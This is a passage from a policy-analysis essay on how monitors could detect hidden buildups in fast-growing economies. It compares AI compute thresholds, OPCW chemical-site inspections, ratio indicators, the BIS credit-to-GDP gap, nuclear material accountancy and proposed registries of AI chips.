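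By the end of 2028, about half of the models above the EU's 10²⁵ line would still be below 10²⁶, while the largest would exceed 10²⁸, more than a hundred times as much computing. A regulator would then learn little from the fact that a model had crossed the line, whereas in 2023 a model above it was close to the best in the world.

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecasts, but they had fitted the method to data from the same years, so the test mainly shows that it can reproduce past counts. For the end of 2024, the method gave a count of 23 AI models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI had counted 24, but Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to its recorded value.

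Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives similar numbers. It projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one, and a median of over 200 by 2030. The agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data, because both extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones.

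In April 2025 about 30 public models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and two exceeded 10²⁶. There is no equally reliable public count for late 2026 to compare with the forecasts. Counting is difficult partly because developers do not always disclose training compute. Epoch AI had a figure for only 44 of 70 notable base models from 2023. It can also be unclear what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3, but a regulator might have to handle them separately.

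The EU has not changed its threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months, which fits the forecast of 32 new ones in 2026.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With 48 new models in 2028, each employee would have one or two to examine. If the unit also had to keep watching every older model above the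 threshold, each would have almost five. Some of those models will never go on sale in Europe, so the true workload may be lower. A larger staff could handle either workload, but it is much less clear that one could handle 10,000 industrial sites.

### Two hundred tonnes of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has used fixed thresholds for far longer. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects factories to check that members obey it. Most of the sites open to inspection are ordinary plants that make none of the chemicals on the Convention's control lists. When the OPCW reached its thousandth such site, it explained that inspectors visit these plants because someone could convert their equipment to make weapons. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention gives the threshold for these plants as 200 tonnes of output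 a year.

The table combines figures from the OPCW's annual reports (OPCW 2003, 2025) and *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman 2015). The inspection figure for 2015 is the number planned.

| | 2002 | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sites open to inspection | 3,990 | 4,278 | 4,441 |
| Inspections of them that year | 32 | 169 | 137 |
| Share inspected | 0.8% | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| Years needed to visit every site once at that rate | 125 | 25 | 32 |

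The number of sites above the threshold rose by only 11% in 22 years, and some of that rise probably came from new declarations, since the number of countries declaring such plants rose from 60 to 80. A site counts once whether it makes 300 tonnes a year or 300,000, so an industry can grow by enlarging its listed plants without adding to the count. The Convention's record therefore cannot show how a fixed threshold would cope with explosive growth, though it does show that inspectors were spread thinly even without such growth.

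The number of inspections depended more on money than on the size of the industry. In 2002 a cash shortage limited the OPCW to 85 of its 132 planned industry inspections of all kinds. The OPCW protected the visits to ordinary plants, because inspectors had reached only 65 of them by the start of that year. Members later agreed to raise the yearly total from 209 in 2011 to 241 in 2014, with all the extra visits going to ordinary plants. The total stayed at 241 until 2019, fell to about 80 in each of the next two years, and recovered only to 200 by 2024.

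With so few visits, the choice of sites matters. When inspections of ordinary plants began in 2000, the OPCW first picked a country at random, giving each an equal chance, and then picked a plant within it at random. A plant in a country with hundreds of them was therefore much less likely to be visited than the only plant in a small country. From 2008 the OPCW drew plants directly, with odds that depended on how many plants a country had and what they did.

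OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out the version used from 2012. Each site gets a relevance score:

score = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

N is the number of relevant plants on the site. M is 3 if output is between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year, and 1 otherwise. G is 1, 3 or 7 depending on the type of product. P is 7 if any plant makes organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and 1 otherwise. A is 1 unless inspectors have visited within the past ten years, in which case it is smaller and rises with time.

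A never-inspected site with four plants, an output of 5,000 tonnes, the most relevant type of product and some phosphorus chemistry scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1, or 1,176. A single plant that makes 50,000 tonnes of an unremarkable product scores 1. Once a site is over the threshold, its size therefore matters much less than what it makes. The OPCW ranks each country's uninspected sites by score and divides them into thirds. Apart from repeat visits, 85% of inspections go to sites in the top third, 10% to the middle and 5% to the bottom.

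The targeting works, though less well than expected. According to OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), sites scoring 100 or more made up 22% of the total and received 40% of the inspections planned for 2022, so such a site was about 2.4 times as likely to be selected as a lower-scoring one. In 2011 the OPCW had expected them to receive 54%. Within each third, a higher score made little or no difference to a site's chance of inspection.

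Other parts of the method would also cause problems in a country that grew very fast. To spread inspections fairly around the world, the OPCW gives each country a geographical weight of one plus half the square root of its number of sites in the group being drawn. A country with 16 sites has a weight of 3 and one with 1,600 has a weight of 21, so a hundred times as many sites gives only seven times the weight. The Convention also caps inspections of ordinary plants and those making the least restricted of the listed chemicals. Each country can receive at most 20 of these a year, or three plus 5% of its declared sites if that is lower.

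A country reaches the limit of 20 inspections a year when it has 340 sites, each of which then has up to a 5.9% chance of being inspected that year. If the number of sites then grew by 40% a year for five years, the country would have about 1,830, and the maximum chance would fall to 1.1% however large the OPCW's budget was. Several countries already reached the limit in the plan for 2022, and the OPCW moved their remaining inspections elsewhere. Such rules reassure members that inspectors will not single them out, but monitors looking for a buildup would want to spend more of their time where industry is growing fastest.

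### Lines that rise

Monitors who cannot keep up with the number of flags could raise the threshold in proportion to the economy. US merger law does this. Firms must notify the government before completing a merger above a certain value, and officials adjust that value each year for growth in gross national product. This keeps ordinary growth and inflation from making small deals reportable.

Indexing the thresholds for industrial sites would hold down the number of flags by letting larger and larger sites go unexamined. A 10 MW threshold indexed to 40% annual growth would reach 54 MW after five years and 289 MW after ten. Fewer flags would not justify this if 10 MW of computing, or 200 tonnes of chemical capacity, were enough to do serious harm by itself. Indexing makes more sense when the danger is that a buildup could overpower others, because their strength is growing too. An arsenal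 that could defeat a country today might be unable to after five years of 40% growth, if the country had put some of that growth into its defences.

Indexing also means measuring the economy again. In the earlier example, growth was 34% or 21% depending on which year's prices statisticians used. After five years at those rates, the indexed threshold would be 43 MW or 26 MW. Monitors would do better to index to something they can count themselves than to rely on figures from a government that may exaggerate its growth.

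A limit on the number of chips allows more computing as chips improve. One of the forecasts that Kumar and Manning draw on has the performance of new chips growing by a factor of 1.65 a year. At that rate, a limit of 10,000 chips would allow about 12 times as much computing after five years. Monitors can avoid this by setting the limit in operations or H100-equivalents. But a limit that was safe when regulators set it in those units could become too high if better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous capability.

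A regulator can instead flag anything within a factor of ten of the largest known example. For AI models, Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could identify the largest model at the start of each quarter and apply the rule to every model trained in the next three months. The median forecast is that this would flag 14 to 16 models a year, a workload an office can plan for.

That stability depends on how many developers keep up with the leader. The 90% interval for the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest in a single year is about 6 to 35, and the observed counts were 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch AI expects the number of notable models in this range to grow by 11% a year and reach 11 in 2030, but its scenarios range from 3 to 56. One unusually large model could also raise the threshold enough to exclude most of its competitors at once.

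A more serious problem is that a relative line doesn't track absolute danger. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the amount of computing a model could use without crossing the relative line would grow almost 100-fold in three years and about 2,000-fold in five. If a certain amount of computing is enough to produce a model that can help design a weapon, the relative line eventually passes that amount and stops flagging such models, just as more developers become able to train them.

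A relative line is therefore best for new dangers, since these are likely to appear first in the largest systems. It also suits a race in which the main concern is the leader's advantage. Kumar and Manning similarly say that the choice depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of computing or from closeness to the frontier. Regulators could use both lines, with a full evaluation for models near the frontier and a lighter check for everything above the fixed amount.

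### Large and undeclared

Monitors can also keep the threshold fixed and require owners to declare everything above it. A site is then suspicious only if it is above the threshold and undeclared. Lawful growth no longer produces flags as long as owners report it, and the threshold can stay low enough to catch an amount that is dangerous whatever the size of the economy. Of the three repairs, only this one suits bomb materials, toxic chemicals or any computing site that would be dangerous at a known size.

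The number of false flags that remain then depends on the quality of the list, which had large gaps in the Convention's early years. OPCW's *Consolidated Unclassified Verification Implementation Report* (2003) records that almost 30% of members' initial declarations were still missing at the end of 1999, more than two and a half years after the Convention took effect. This usually appeared to be due to missing laws and poor preparation, so an undeclared plant was weak evidence of bad intent. The major chemical producers later corrected their declarations, but the OPCW still doubted that every country had found all its declarable plants. In mid-2001 its staff began searching public sources for plants that members might have missed and sending the results to those members.

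The system was much better by 2024, when members updated the entries for 99.5% of declarable ordinary plants, although only 76 of the 102 countries that reported on the previous year's activities did so on time. A similar rate would greatly narrow the search for a hidden site. If 99.5% of the 53,800 large sites in the earlier example were declared, 269 lawful ones would be undeclared. One hidden site among them would make up 0.4% of the undeclared sites, compared with 0.002% of all large sites. Officials could clear many of the 269 by asking the owner or the government for the missing paperwork. More sites would probably be missing in practice, because the 99.5% covers only plants that members already knew about.

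Yearly lists would also go out of date quickly. Under the Convention, members have until 31 March to report the previous year's activity, so just before a new list arrives, the old one describes the industry as it was fifteen months earlier. At 3% growth, about 4% of sites would be newer than the list. At 40% growth, 34% would be, or more than 18,000 of the 53,800. Almost all of these newer sites would be large, undeclared and legal. In a fast-growing economy, owners would therefore need to declare a site before they start building it, as some proposals for AI hardware would require.

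A declaration also does not prove what happens inside a site, so inspectors would still have to visit a sample. In 2024 the OPCW's 200 industry inspections left no unresolved doubts about compliance, but 11 raised issues needing further attention and 108 ended with a request to add information to the declaration. Three visits to ordinary plants were unnecessary because errors in the declarations had made the sites appear subject to inspection.

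For sites that are not on the list, the Convention has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, which any member can request if it suspects another of breaking the rules. No member had requested one by the end of 2002, and none did in 2024. Monitors who found a large undeclared complex would need a government willing to make the request, and in an economy growing by 40% a year, the complex could expand with each month of hesitation.

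## Ratios between indicators, and ledgers of supply and use

Monitors could compare two quantities that grow together, rather than comparing a growing economy with a fixed threshold. A ratio indicator divides one measured quantity by another, such as electricity used per unit of output. If both grow by 40% a year, the ratio stays the same, so ordinary growth raises no alarm.

Suppose a country's legitimate load is E, its recorded output is Y, and a hidden complex draws H. Monitors then measure

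(E + H) / Y = (E / Y) × (1 + H / E)

With the earlier figures of 500 GW and 5 GW, the complex raises E/Y by 1%. Growth cancels out of E/Y but still lowers H/E, so the effect of a complex that stays at 5 GW shrinks as the country grows.

Using a ratio lets monitors replace the growth forecast with a measurement of output. Suppose they expect 40% growth, give or take 5 percentage points. After a year, the forecast load has an error of 3.6%, which combines with a 2% error in reading the load to give a total of 4.1%. With a ratio, if output is also measured with a 2% error, the total is only 2.8%. At 3% growth, give or take half a point, the total error with a forecast is 2.1%, and switching to a ratio would raise it to 2.8%. Ratios are therefore more useful in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one, provided that E/Y stays steady.

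### Industries that grow at different speeds

E/Y would probably change while an economy was automating. The second part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* models 71 US industries as they shift from their present mix to the one that grows fastest. In this scenario, machines do all the work and household consumption stays at today's level. Machinery and primary metals start from a small base and double within months, construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities, which are mostly electricity, take years. The table gives Binder's doubling times for utilities, with the implied yearly growth in brackets.

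| Utilities output reaches | 2 times today's | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants run as now | 4.3 years (17%) | 6.2 years (44%) | 7.7 years (59%) |
| Plants run around the clock | 2.4 years (33%) | 3.8 years (64%) | 4.9 years (88%) |

These figures assume that new plants start work immediately. With realistic construction delays, the first doubling in the bottom row takes about four years instead of 2.4.

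Suppose that metal producers use 50 GW of the country's 500 GW. In one year their output and their load both double, while everyone else's load grows by 10%. The total load rises by 19%, to 595 GW. National electricity use per tonne of metal falls by about 40%, and metal output per unit of national electricity use rises by 68%, although nobody has hidden anything. A hidden 5 GW load would change either ratio by less than 1%. Someone watching metal output for signs of rearmament would see strong apparent signs of it in every automating country at once.

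To predict the change, monitors would have to forecast each industry's growth instead of total growth. If they expected metal output to grow by 100% and it grew by 105%, the ratio would be off by about 2%, more than twice the effect of the complex.

In Binder's model, every industry grows at nearly the same rate after a few doublings, so ratios such as electricity per tonne of metal should become steady. This would take perhaps six to eight years, and much of the buildup that monitors are looking for could be over by then.

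Ratios between indicators can reveal an unusual mix of industries, but Binder's model implies that they can't show what an ordinary mix is for. Over a long enough period, the fastest way to produce a large amount of almost anything is to expand machinery, metals and power first and switch to the final product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip does best to join the motorway early and leave it late. A country that wants a vast arsenal and one that wants a vast number of houses would therefore have similar industrial ratios for most of the buildup.

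Ratios between indicators can drift quickly, as they already have in computing. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity measured in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Both measures cover the same chips, but the ratio between them rose by 77% because newer chips have better memory and faster connections. Computing per watt also improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

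A ratio works much better between close equivalents. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 864 H100-equivalents for each megawatt of computing equipment in March 2026. Applying that ratio to the 850 MW run by the cloud company CoreWeave gives 734,000 H100-equivalents, within 6% of a separate estimate based on CoreWeave's disclosures. A ratio based on the power needs of an actual H100, 679 per megawatt, would have given 577,000, which is 26% below the separate estimate. Monitors would need to keep updating such ratios with data from sites they had inspected.

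### The credit-to-GDP gap

Financial supervisors have more experience with a ratio alarm than anyone else. Lending grows in any growing economy, so its size alone gives little warning of a banking crisis. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, therefore divide the debts of households and non-financial companies by GDP and ask how far the result is above its usual path:

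gap = 100 × credit / GDP − trend

The trend comes from a Hodrick–Prescott filter, which draws a smooth line through the data. It chooses the trend values τ that make the following sum as small as possible, where y is the ratio in each quarter:

Σ (yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ [(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first part penalises distance between the line and the data, and the second penalises bends in the line. A larger λ gives a straighter line. Economists who study ordinary business cycles set λ to 1,600 for quarterly data, but the credit gap uses 400,000 because credit booms last much longer. At that setting, a swing in the ratio has to last about 40 years before half of it counts as trend. The filter is one-sided, which means that for each quarter it uses only the data available up to then, as a supervisor at the time would have had to.

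In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, tied a capital buffer to the gap. The suggested buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 percentage points, then rises in a straight line to its maximum of 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points. If credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points and the suggested buffer is 1.25%.

Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis compared the credit gap with other possible warning signs across several dozen countries in *Anchoring Countercyclical Capital Buffers* (2011). They counted a signal as correct if a crisis followed within three years, and looked for thresholds that caught at least two-thirds of crises with as few false signals as possible. The credit gap was the best single indicator. It was above its lower threshold in the United States and Spain well before the 2007–2008 crisis. It gave no useful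 warning in Germany, where banks lost money on foreign assets that domestic credit figures did not cover.

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time*, tested how well supervisors could have known the US credit-to-GDP gap at the time. They compared each real-time figure with the one calculated later from the full series and found revisions as large as the gap itself. Corrections to the credit and GDP data explained little of this. Most of the revision came from re-estimating the trend. The trend is least reliable at the end of a series, where a monitor always has to work, because there are no later readings to show whether a rise was a boom or a lasting change.

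Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014) reply that this is the wrong test. Supervisors need a real-time gap that predicts crises, and it can do so even if it differs from the gap calculated twenty years later. That is a good answer for banking, where researchers can check the real-time gap against dozens of past crises. It helps much less with hidden industrial buildups, because there is no comparable list of past cases for choosing a threshold.

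The gap also raises false alarms when credit outgrows GDP for good reasons. This can happen for many years without becoming dangerous when families in a poorer country first get access to mortgages. The trend adjusts slowly, so the gap persists. Defenders of the gap answer that it still predicts crises in emerging economies, though less well, and that the Basel guide leaves the decision to national authorities. Drehmann and Yetman (2018) tried replacing the filter with a forecast from past values of the ratio. The forecast did poorly when they estimated it separately for each country. It did slightly better than the standard gap when they estimated it for all countries together, but a policymaker could expect only one fewer wrong call over ten years.

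Repullo and Saurina (2011) pointed out that strong GDP growth also lowers the credit-to-GDP ratio, so a supervisor who mechanically followed the ratio's gap from its trend would tend to ask banks for less capital in good times. When Ireland's GDP jumped by 26% in 2015, a debt of 250% of GDP would have dropped to 198% without any repayment. Similarly, if a few companies moved their patents to a country, the rise in GDP could hide a secret industrial complex in the country's ratio of electricity use to GDP.

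An automating economy would have the same trouble as a country where mortgages are new, but in nearly every industry and much faster. Users of the credit gap generally want at least ten years of data before they trust the trend, and in ten years an economy growing 40% a year would become 29 times as large.

### Material unaccounted for

Ratios depend on a stable relationship between two quantities. A material balance needs only the fact that matter does not vanish. It is a ledger that subtracts accounted-for uses and stocks from known supply and examines the remainder. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses such ledgers to check that nobody has taken plutonium or enriched uranium from civilian plants. The remainder is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

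MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, adds 8,000 kg, ships 7,990 kg and ends with 470 kg has 40 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF). This could be theft, but it could also be plutonium stuck in pipes or the result of small measurement errors. Inspectors compare the MUF with the standard error of the whole balance.

They also compare it with the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, the IAEA sets this at 8 kg. At a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium, the agency expects a standard error of about 1% of the year's throughput. If the plant processes 8,000 kg a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If it doubles its throughput, the error doubles to 160 kg, but the significant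 quantity is still 8 kg.

To keep false alarms at 5%, inspectors would have to ignore any MUF below 1.645 standard errors, which is 132 kg here. A loss of 8 kg would then trigger the alarm about 6% of the time, hardly more often than no loss at all. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be

3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

or about 33 significant quantities.

In *Are IAEA Safeguards on Plutonium Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* (1990), Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considered a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. He calculated that the smallest loss annual accounting could reliably detect was nearly a quarter of a tonne of plutonium, about 30 significant quantities. Japan began building a plant of that capacity at Rokkasho in 1993, designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, but its owner has postponed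 its completion more than two dozen times.

In 2003 Japan's government reported that the country's much smaller plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than the records of incoming fuel implied, a shortfall of about 3%. Officials later attributed all but 59 kg of the shortfall to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of what the fuel had contained. No one found evidence of theft, but the investigation could only explain the discrepancy after the fact, and the remaining 59 kg was still seven significant quantities.

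Large losses do show up in material accounts. In 2005 an accounting discrepancy at the THORP plant in Britain led operators to send in a camera, and they found that a broken pipe had leaked liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium into a sealed chamber. The leak had gone unnoticed for months.

Proportional error therefore has the same effect in a single plant as in the national total, where it hid the 5 GW complex. How much it matters in a growing industry depends on whether plants become larger or more numerous. If one plant's throughput grows tenfold, its error rises from 80 kg to 800 kg. If the industry instead has ten plants of the original size, each with its own ledger, the error at each stays at 80 kg, but false alarms become more likely. With a 5% annual false-alarm rate per plant, ten compliant plants have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

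### More frequent balances, and cameras

Inspectors can reduce the error by calculating the balance more often. The 8,000 kg plant handles 667 kg in a month, and a 1% error on that is 6.7 kg. With a monthly balance, inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a sudden loss of 22 kg, compared with 263 kg for an annual balance. In near-real-time accountancy, they calculate a balance every few days or weeks and use instruments to track liquid in the tanks while the plant runs.

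Inspectors would also have to draw up balances more often as throughput grew. If throughput grew by 40% a year for five years, the monthly error would rise to 36 kg, and inspectors would need a balance every six days to bring the error per balance back to 6.7 kg. Shortening the interval helps only up to a point, because each balance includes a measurement of everything inside the plant, and the error in that measurement does not shrink with the interval.

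Slow losses are harder to detect. Much of the 1% comes from calibration errors that affect every batch in the same direction, so twelve monthly errors of 6.7 kg can add up to 80 kg instead of cancelling. Inspectors can apply sequential tests to the series, including Page's running total, but they first have to correct for the link between consecutive months. One month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so if they measure it too high, the first MUF comes out too low and the second too high. Avenhaus and Jaech (1981) showed that against the pattern of losses that is hardest to detect, even the best test on shorter periods does no better than one balance for the whole year. Frequent balances mainly help inspectors detect sudden losses sooner.

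The other remedy is to watch the material instead of weighing it. Inspectors seal containers and use cameras and radiation detectors to record undeclared movements. At Rokkasho, they also checked the pipework during construction, and the IAEA shares a laboratory on the site with Japanese authorities. Growth does not weaken this evidence, because a recording of an unexplained transfer is just as informative when throughput has doubled. But inspectors can watch only the routes they know about, and cameras in a declared plant don't show what happens in an undeclared one.

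### A ledger of AI chips

AI chips might suit a material balance better than electricity does, because nearly all of them come from a few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. They call these chips, but the numbers match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The holdings Epoch AI gives for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI also add up to 15.7 million.

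| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Seven named companies | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese customers, through official channels | 1.1 million | 6% |
| Others | 3.4 million | 17% |

Most of the last row is probably ordinary business. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses it for owners that are not among the largest cloud companies, leading AI developers or Chinese customers. Dozens of smaller cloud firms may own more than half of it. Many of them overlap with "sovereign AI" projects, in which governments outside the United States encourage local companies to build computing capacity. These projects brought in 15% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025.

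Some of the remainder did leave official channels. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It draws on two estimates, one of the hardware missing from legitimate supply (about 530,000) and one of the hardware for sale inside China (about 700,000). Their agreement is encouraging, but both ranges are wide, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If none of these chips came from the largest known buyers, as Epoch AI assumes, they would make up about a fifth of the "others", with a range of 9% to 48%.

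Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many more of the chips outside the named companies and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The main advantage of a ledger is that this limit holds however well the owner has hidden the building. But it depends on the accuracy of the estimate of total supply. The limit is also high, since a million H100-equivalents would be ten times what Colossus 1 held in September 2024.

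The bookkeeping is not yet accurate enough to give much confidence in that last million. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error: it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "others" category. This had inflated that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, 5% of all AI computing. If the 3.4 million in the table predates the correction, the true figure is closer to 2.4 million.

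Other errors partly cancel. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates Google's own chips at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That range is wider than the supposed million, but Google owned all of those chips in 2025, so a mistake changes supply and accounted-for stock by the same amount. Nvidia's chips are a bigger problem because Epoch AI infers who bought them from company accounts and analysts' estimates of each customer's share of revenue. Nvidia made more than half of the world's stock, so every percentage point credited to the wrong group of buyers moves more than 100,000 H100-equivalents into or out of the remainder.

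### How the remainder grows

If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will rise from 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 53 million at the end of 2026. The table extends this projection two more years and assumes that the percentage outside the seven named companies stays the same.

| End of year | World total | Outside the named companies (22%) | Unaccounted for after further tracing (5%) | Share that monitors must trace to keep 4.5 million outside |
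|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 4.5 million | 1 million | 78% |
| 2026 | 53 million | 12 million | 2.6 million | 91% |
| 2027 | 137 million | 30 million | 6.8 million | 97% |
| 2028 | 355 million | 79 million | 18 million | 99% |

By the end of 2028, the unaccounted-for 5% would nearly equal the world's entire stock three years earlier. To keep the untraced amount from growing, monitors would have to raise the traced share from 78% to about 99%. The last few percent would be the hardest to trace because small owners publish less.

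The percentage may change. Epoch AI found that the five largest owners raised their share from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, which makes tracing easier. But the amount held by everyone else still grew quickly. The world's stock tripled during 2025, so if the top five still held 63% when the year began, everyone else's holdings rose from about 2.5 million H100-equivalents to 5.9 million. There are also signs that ownership is becoming less concentrated. Nvidia said that smaller customers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026, and Anthropic has begun to buy chips that previously went only to Google.

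Fast growth also widens the gap between the number of chips sold and the number running in data centres. Vendors record a sale when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may start running weeks or months later. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave needed about three months to install new chips in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, 9% of all chips sold are not yet running with a five-week delay, and 21% with a three-month delay. At 3% growth, ignoring replacements, the figures would be 0.3% and 0.7%. Monitors who compared sales with working data centres would therefore find between 1.8 and 4.3 million H100-equivalents missing from the 2025 stock, even if every owner were honest.

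Ledgers for a single trade route can reveal discrepancies that are too small to see in world totals. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, the difference would be roughly 80,000 to 110,000 chips, far too few to notice in global sales figures. The gap does not prove smuggling, because customs offices often record where goods were made rather than where they were last shipped from, so servers that travelled through a third country could explain part of it. But it gives investigators a specific route to examine, and growth elsewhere does not obscure it.

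Customs records also give a second estimate of where the world's chips are. Epoch AI used them to calculate that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. The ledger of owners gives 5.5%, or 8.8% after adding the central estimate for smuggled chips. The customs figure is fairly close to the 8.8%, though it covers a later period and counts chips by location instead of by owner.

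### Counting chips one by one

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between plants that handle material in bulk, such as liquid plutonium, and places that hold it in separate items. A reactor's fuel comes in numbered assemblies, so inspectors count them, and the expected material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. Chips are also separate items, but the present ledger treats them as a bulk material because it infers their number from revenue, so its error grows with sales.

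*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that would give every advanced chip a unique identifier and record its movements from the factory to its destruction, and compares this to nuclear material accountancy. According to the paper, such a registry would be easier to enforce than one for most goods, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips of the required sophistication. Koopmanschap and Barten add that TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Monitors could therefore check the number of chips against the amount of memory shipped. That ratio is more dependable than electricity per unit of output, because each model of chip has a fixed amount of memory regardless of changes in the economy.

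Clerical mistakes would still grow with the industry. If one record in a thousand were wrong, 50 million chips would produce 50,000 mismatches. But an investigator could follow up each mismatch, because it would have a serial number, a last known owner and a date, which a statistical remainder of 50,000 chips would not.

Tracking chips also addresses a weakness of searching for buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking chips partly because developers may be able to train one model across many separate clusters of about 5,000 chips, each small enough for a government to hide. Even a thorough map of large sites, such as Epoch AI's, would miss these clusters. A million unaccounted-for H100s would be enough to fill 200 of them.

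A new registry would omit chips already sold, and a material balance can't give a reliable remainder if the opening stock is unknown. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registries. It predicts that this would reduce unaccounted-for computing power to about the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer chips, but gives no number. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if every new chip went straight into a monitored facility, monitors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

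Growth helps here because unregistered older chips become a shrinking share of the world's computing. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, about 85% of it will be less than two years old two years after a registry opens. A million old H100s would then matter much less in a race for the largest share of the world's computing, but they would be just as dangerous if a million were already enough to build something harmful.

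The registry would also have to stay accurate after delivery. The cloud provider Megaspeed reportedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia, and the discrepancy emerged only when someone compared its purchases with what was on site. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview from October 2026, Tavenner reports growing interest among US policymakers in ways to verify a chip's location, which could make such comparisons routine. Even a chip in the right building may be used by someone other than its owner. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing they use, so a complete list of owners would still have to be matched with a list of customers.

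## Shares of the total as a warning sign

A complete list of who uses the world's chips would also show each user's share of the total. Shares, such as a country's percentage of world output, change only when some actors grow faster than others. If everyone grows by 40% in a year, every share stays the same, so monitors don't have to forecast how fast the world will grow.

In Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay about a proposed AI agreement between the United States and China, the US economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. The ratio of US to Chinese output therefore rises by a factor of 2.5/2, or 1.25, every year. If the two start out equal, the US economy is about nine times as large as China's after ten years. Their combined output grows more than 5,000-fold in that time, but the US share rises fairly smoothly, from 50% to 56% after one year, 75% after five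 and 90% after ten.

Shares depend on the ratio of the two growth factors, so growth of 29% against 3% would change them as fast as in Alexander's example. Historical differences in growth were much smaller. Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* reports that income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, an average difference in growth of 0.7% a year. At the rates in Alexander's example, the same fivefold change would take about seven years.

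### Leaders that pull ahead openly

An alarm based on shares of the total is easiest to interpret if lawful growth leaves those shares roughly constant, but lawful growth driven by AI might shift them. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries began to grow faster than the rest, and identifies clear national leaders in AI investment, performance and adoption.

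Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) goes further and suggests that a lead could widen by itself. Once output can buy more machine labour, growth could keep speeding up. In the essay's simplest model, a country that starts with output Y₀ has

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

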